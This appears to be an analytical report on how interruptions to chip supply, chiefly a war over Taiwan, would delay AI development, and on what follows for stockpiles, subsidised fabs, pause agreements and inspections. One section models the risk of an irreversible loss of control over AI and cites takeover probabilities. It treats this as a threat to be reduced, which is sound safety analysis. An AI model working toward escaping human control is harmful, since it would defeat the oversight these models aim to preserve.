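For most forecasts, a war over Taiwan changes the range of dates more than the median. If the chance of war is 2% a year, there is about a 5% chance of one before a milestone due in 30 months. A war halfway through that period would delay the milestone by 3.7 years, so the average delay is about two months. The median hardly moves, because it becomes the date by which the original forecast gave a 53% chance instead of 50%. Leaving out the war therefore causes little error in a median but a lot in a 95% range.

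### Research on a fixed stock of chips

These delays depend on Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so AI systems can't speed it up by doing research themselves. This excludes what some forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by 45%, compared with 50% without them. But a workforce of AI researchers could grow much faster than OpenAI's staff, which they assumed was growing 1.6-fold a year.

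Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill, work out when AI research could keep accelerating on fixed chips. They multiply three numbers:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, which they put at 1, since both have roughly tripled each year
- how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency
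- how much each extra point adds to research effort

The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1/6.5, which gives their 15% threshold. They estimate the actual gain at only 9%.

Newer evidence suggests that the feedback is stronger than that. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

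Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Part of the progress comes from bigger training runs, so if better algorithms account for the whole doubling, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Cotra's guess rises to about ten times because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

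Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts the assumption that experiments have not sped up. A company has a strong incentive to give more chips to researchers who work faster. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for these extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If that is right, a halt in chip deliveries would remove much of the acceleration.

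Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, suppose labour and research compute normally triple each year, so algorithms improve threefold. If compute stopped growing, effective labour would have to grow 7.4-fold a year to keep algorithms improving at the same speed. To also make up for the missing growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve ninefold a year, which would require labour to grow 54-fold.

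Cotra's tenfold gain in productivity, combined with a tripling of staff, would increase effective labour 30-fold if both happened within a year. That is enough to keep algorithms improving at the old rate without new chips, but not enough to keep AI as a whole on its trend. The gain would also have to be repeated every year. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so during a halt every chip they used would be unavailable for experiments.

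Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect a burst of progress to fade. If a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, they can at most halve the total compute. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double in speed.

ronbodkin makes a similar argument about research judgement. AI systems can learn which small experiments will succeed at large scale, because the results come back quickly and are easy to score. It is harder for them to learn whether a better score reflects something useful in the real world. Giving AI slower progress on that second skill is the main reason ronbodkin's date for TED-AI is February 2029. With equal progress on both, the date moves to June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's median.

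No developer has done research for long on a fixed stock of chips, so nobody has observed the case that an interruption would create. Anthropic's acceleration happened while chip supply was growing quickly, but it is still some evidence against the proportional rule. Chip sales across the industry grew more slowly after 2024 than before, so if Anthropic's own compute followed the industry's, its progress should have slowed instead of doubling. The best defense of the rule is Tadepalli's explanation that Anthropic's research compute grew unusually fast, and the company could test this by publishing the figures.

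Algorithms would probably keep improving through a halt of a year or so, and the table's delays for a war are likely too long. They would be much too long if AI research comes close to sustaining itself before the war begins. But removing the need for chips entirely would require labour gains larger than even Cotra's estimate, year after year.

### Delaying one training run

Developers are deliberately slowing some of their own work, and forecasts of the effect offer a rough check on these delays. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

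Each day of postponement thus delays progress by about an hour and a half. Researchers keep using the chips during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use any better methods they find in the meantime.

Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). This is compatible with Lifland's view, because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with rivals that are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, while Lifland was estimating when anyone would reach a dangerous level of ability.

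The group has also estimated the effect of stricter limits.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | 2 months to full automation, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Cap the share of compute used for capabilities research at 15% | About a year |

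The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which assumes the cap starts in January 2027. The group advocates such caps, and all four estimates come from its own modelling, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Of the four, the cap is most like a loss of chips because it takes compute away from research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% cuts research compute by about three quarters. A year-long halt in chip deliveries would cause a similar but somewhat smaller reduction, leaving the installed base 60% below its trend.

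However, a cap on research compute slows progress immediately, as *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) points out. A halt in deliveries acts later and more gradually, so it should cause a shorter delay than the year that Larsen and Dean estimate for the cap. The proportional rule gives a delay of about four months for a year-long halt and a milestone that needs four times today's compute.

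## What follows for companies, governments and safety work

An AI company that fears an interruption would do better to install its spare chips than to store them. Suppose two companies have each bought 100,000 chips when deliveries stop. One has installed all of them, and the other has installed 80,000 and now installs the 20,000 it kept in reserve. Both then have the same compute, but the second company went without the use of a fifth of its chips until deliveries stopped. The only chips worth storing are those kept to replace failures and those still waiting for electricity.

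### Stocks, second sources and contracts

Stocks make more sense earlier in the supply chain, where a cheap input can hold up an expensive product. A stock pays for itself if:

p × v > c

Here p is the yearly chance that the company needs the stock, v is the profit that each dollar of stock saves if the company needs it, and c is the yearly cost of holding a dollar's worth, including interest, storage and loss of value. The table applies this to three months' supply of three inputs. All the numbers are invented, and each interruption is assumed to last long enough to use up the stock.

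| Input | Value of stock | Holding cost per year | Chance of need per year | Profit saved per dollar of stock | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, for a chip designer | $300 million | $105 million | 1% | $8 | $24 million |
| EUV photoresist, for a fab | $15 million | $1.5 million | 0.5% | $50 | $3.8 million |
| Helium, for a fab | $3 million | $0.45 million | 0.5% | $200 | $3 million |

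The HBM stock costs over four times what it saves, because memory is a large part of an AI chip's price and loses value when a new generation arrives. It would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of needing it were above 4.4%. The helium stock would be worth its cost even if the fab needed it only once in 1,300 years. A chip designer therefore needs a good estimate of the risk before it buys an HBM stock, but a fab can decide to store helium with a very rough one.

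Each extra month of stock adds less protection than the one before. Only 30% of the chip plants in the record of past halts were still below full output after 60 days, so a third month's stock would go unused in most halts.

According to Marketplace, SK Hynix told Reuters early in the Iran war that it had "long secured diverse supply chains and sufficient inventory" of helium. The company saw almost no chance of being affected, and so far it seems to have been right.

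A second chipmaker is harder to arrange than a second gas supplier. The chip must be redesigned, which takes a year or more, and the new design is of little use if the other maker has no free capacity. After a halt at TSMC, every designer would want that capacity at once. A designer that regularly buys a fifth of its processors from Samsung would keep that supply, while one with an unused design would have to wait for capacity.

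Long-term contracts help with the same problem, since they determine which buyers get chips first in a shortage. They protect buyers less well against an interruption, because suppliers can usually suspend deliveries after a disaster or a war, as QatarEnergy did in March.

### Subsidised fabs

Governments have promised large sums to spread chipmaking across more countries. The United States committed $52.7 billion in its CHIPS and Science Act. The European Union set out to mobilise up to €43 billion to raise its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, according to Salkić and colleagues. Japan offered up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto.

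Only the American programme has added much capacity that could make leading AI processors. TSMC's first Arizona fab is making 4-nanometre chips, and the company planned to start moving equipment into the second at the end of 2026 and into the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second should reach volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December but has given no production date (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

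AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that figure for TSMC's first Arizona fab, counting only chips for Apple. If a wafer yields about 500 working phone processors, that is 200,000 wafers a year, or roughly 7% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre output at the early 2025 rate. Few of those wafers become AI chips today, but the fab could switch new wafers to AI processors in an emergency.

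Japan's new fabs do not yet make leading AI processors, and Europe has lost two of its most prominent projects, Intel's €30 billion fab in Magdeburg and Wolfspeed's plant in Ensdorf. Salkić and colleagues conclude from such cancellations that money alone is not enough.

Promised investment has grown much faster than output. In July 2026, TSMC raised its American plans by $100 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan also provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the supply chain. In December, Deutscher reported another $100 billion in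 *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026). It is unclear whether this is new money or a repeat of July's increase, because GeekRadar still put the total at $265 billion a day later.

The case for these fabs rests almost entirely on the risk of war. In the earlier example, a war caused the loss of 940 days of output when fabs outside Taiwan started with 15% of the world's AI processor production. Starting with 30% would have reduced the loss to about 450 days. If the annual chance of war is 2%, the larger share reduces the average loss by almost 10 days a year. Accidents of all sizes cause the loss of only 1.4 days a year, so protection against earthquakes and fires would not by itself justify the expense of building the fabs.

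The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates on its website Vision of Humanity that a full-scale conflict over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion and a blockade $2.7 trillion. If the annual chance is 2% for a conflict and 1% for a blockade, the expected cost is $227 billion a year. The American programme costs about $5 billion a year over ten years, so by this rough comparison it would pay for itself by preventing a little over 2% of that loss. If the annual chance of a conflict were only 0.5%, it would have to prevent 7%. Fabs in Arizona can't prevent most of the loss, which would come from broken trade and the fighting itself, but 2% is a small share.

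### Reserves of gas

The US government has not replaced the helium reserve that it finished selling in 2024. Its designation of helium as a critical material this October brings financing and closer monitoring, but no purchases of helium. Audrey Robertson, the official responsible, called helium a possible "single point of failure" (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*). The designation also does not remove two obstacles to American production, a lack of refining capacity and slow permits, named in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material* (2026).

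A new helium reserve would be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $500 per thousand cubic feet, a year of Qatar's exports would cost about $1.1 billion, or $55 million a year in interest at 5%. TSMC's revenue was about $280 million a day in early 2025, so the reserve would cover its interest if it saved one day of TSMC's output every five years. But no chipmaker is known to have lost a day of production this year, even without a reserve, so the hospitals and laboratories that chipmakers outbid would gain more from one.

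Taiwan needs natural gas more urgently, because a blockade would cut off fuel for its power stations. In the earlier example, the fabs lost 111 days of output in a 60-day blockade. Doubling the 14-day gas reserve would prevent only 14 of those lost days, because the fabs would still scrap their wafers and recover slowly. A reserve that lasted the full 60 days would prevent all 111. Taiwan could get part of that benefit by planning to supply the fabs first, since TSMC uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity. However, such a plan would be hard to defend to households without power.

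### Whether an interruption would help safety work

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect an interruption to be useful, because it would give safety researchers more time before much stronger systems arrive. The argument needs four premises:

1. Fewer new chips would slow the development of stronger AI.
2. Safety research would continue in the meantime.
3. What researchers learned would still protect people from later, stronger models.
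4. The extra time spent with existing models, and whatever followed the interruption, would not add more danger than the research removed.

The strongest part of the argument is that a halt at TSMC would affect every company that buys from it, without any of them having to trust the others. Deliberate pauses are weakest on this point, because if one government orders its own companies to stop, foreign rivals keep going.

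The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when extra time reduces total risk. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and TED-AI. At any moment, the hazard of an irreversible loss of control over AI is:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having the current model in use, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A pause removes the danger of taking steps but leaves the danger of the current model. The value of pausing for a month is therefore:

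v = m × A − w

The value of a month's pause is mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of waiting with the current AI model. At the start of the period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so a pause is well worth taking. Full-speed development is assumed to take 18 months, and the value of a pause turns negative at about month 16, when the current AI model is dangerous and little of the hazard is left to prevent.

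Gan starts from a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation, figures that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives as an example. The drop from 75% to 40% is an assumption of Gan's model, not a finding, because Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause produces the 40%. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%.

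In the model, a one-year pause can lower the probability of catastrophe even if researchers learn nothing from it, provided compute keeps growing. The developer then resumes with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level. Such a pause lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points if it begins at the start, but raises it if it begins after month 12.8. If compute does not grow, a pause without learning only adds risk.

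An interruption of chip supply is almost the reverse of this pause, since research continues while compute stops growing. Gan does not model such an interruption, but the same equations apply. If chip deliveries stop for a year at the start of the period and compute then grows at its old rate, development takes 25 months instead of 18. If safety researchers keep learning at their usual monthly rate, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. If they learn nothing in the extra seven months, the probability rises to 81%. The benefit depends on the second and third premises, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

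Timing is a bigger weakness. If deliveries stop at month 12 instead, development takes only about one month longer, because existing chips and increasingly capable AI researchers can finish the work. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most late in development, when the risk is highest and AI systems can help most with safety research. A government can time a pause for that period, but an earthquake is as likely to come too early as too late.

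A planned pause also frees compute. In Gan's model, developers normally give half their compute to research on stronger models and 5% to safety. Moving that half to safety makes researchers learn 2.2 times as fast, while ending dedicated safety work halves their learning speed. A supply interruption frees no chips, and a company that runs short may cut safety work first. Universities and non-profit groups would probably suffer more, since they cannot outbid the leading developers for rented compute. The companies with the most chips would keep most of their speed, and fewer outsiders could check their work.

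Compute would grow faster after a short interruption than before it. If chipmakers had kept adding capacity during a three-month halt, the installed base would grow 2.9-fold in the following year instead of the usual 2.5-fold. Gan assumes that each step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Under that assumption, faster growth reduces risk because less time is spent at each level. If fast steps are more dangerous because developers have less time to notice problems, the rebound could cancel part of the gain.

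A war over Taiwan accounts for most of the expected loss of chips. It is the interruption that would delay AI development the most, but also the one least suitable for safety work. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that if governments noticed AI's importance during a war, they might attack data centres, start secret projects and leave little room for safety research or cooperation.

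People who work on AI safety therefore have little reason to hope for an interruption, or to oppose fabs in Arizona on the grounds that the fabs would shorten one. As a precaution, developers could promise now not to reduce safety research's share of compute during a shortage. The promise would constrain them only if a shortage came.

### Who would gain ground

A halt in Taiwanese chip production could favor the United States or China, depending on how much of its normal chip supply each kept. As an invented example, suppose American companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. A war leaves the United States with 15% of its usual deliveries and China with 60%, and both then raise production by 50% a year. After a year, the American lead would shrink from ten to one to about seven to one. If China also kept only 15%, the lead would not change.

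The United States might fare better than China, partly because China also depends on Taiwanese chips. American companies would keep a much larger installed base of chips, and Washington would probably end legal sales to China and crack down on smuggling. China's fabs also need foreign machines and materials, including helium, which the United States produces more of than any other country.

According to Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis*, export controls have already forced China to learn to manage without Taiwan, while the United States still gets nearly all its compute from TSMC's plants there.

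This second argument seems stronger for the ratio between the two countries, because China probably makes well over 15% of its own AI chips. The United States would still be ahead for several years. A fire or earthquake at TSMC should also narrow the gap, but by much less, and a helium shortage should widen it.

China could also gain without a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that it might blockade Taiwan or seize outlying islands to win looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology in a settlement.

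A smaller American lead would leave less time for caution. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* points out that if the United States and China had about equal compute, neither would have a lead that gave it time to fix a dangerous model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

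### Inspecting the plants or attacking them

Concentrated production could make an agreement to limit AI easier to enforce. Almost every leading AI chip passes through a few plants, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using the chip supply as leverage by barring countries without certified AI rules from importing advanced chips.

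Gan's second paper shows why cheap inspection matters. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth keeping for both sides until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If counting chips at a few plants made monitoring much cheaper, a pause could last a year longer, though that would still be shorter than the five years of Plan A. Halting chip production on both sides would also help, because compute would stop growing.

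Counting chips as they leave the factory would miss those already sold and any that China makes in secret. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, although inspections can reveal military secrets. That is less of a problem at fabs than at data centres, because the locations of fabs are already well known.

Their known locations also make them targets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the strongest version of this worry, pointing to several dates that fall close together. China's military has a readiness target of 2027, Xi may face his last Party Congress as leader late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Leaders of American AI companies expect human-level AI in the same period. If Chinese leaders came to share that expectation, they would have political and technological reasons to act at once. China's use of rare-earth controls in 2025 suggests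 that it is increasingly willing to escalate.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues nearly the opposite, that dependence on Taiwan gives the United States a strong interest in defending it. It predicts that the Pax Silica Declaration of January 2026, an American-led agreement on chip supply that Taiwan supports, will deepen their interdependence. By April the signatories included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Qatar, which together supply lithography machines, photoresist, memory and helium. The same group could enforce a rule on chip imports.

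Dependence on Taiwan can make Washington more willing to defend the island and Beijing more willing to attack it. Beijing's willingness depends partly on what China would lose if the fabs stopped. An agreement that guaranteed China chips in return for inspections would give it a reason to keep the fabs running, and a rule that cut off its supply would remove one.
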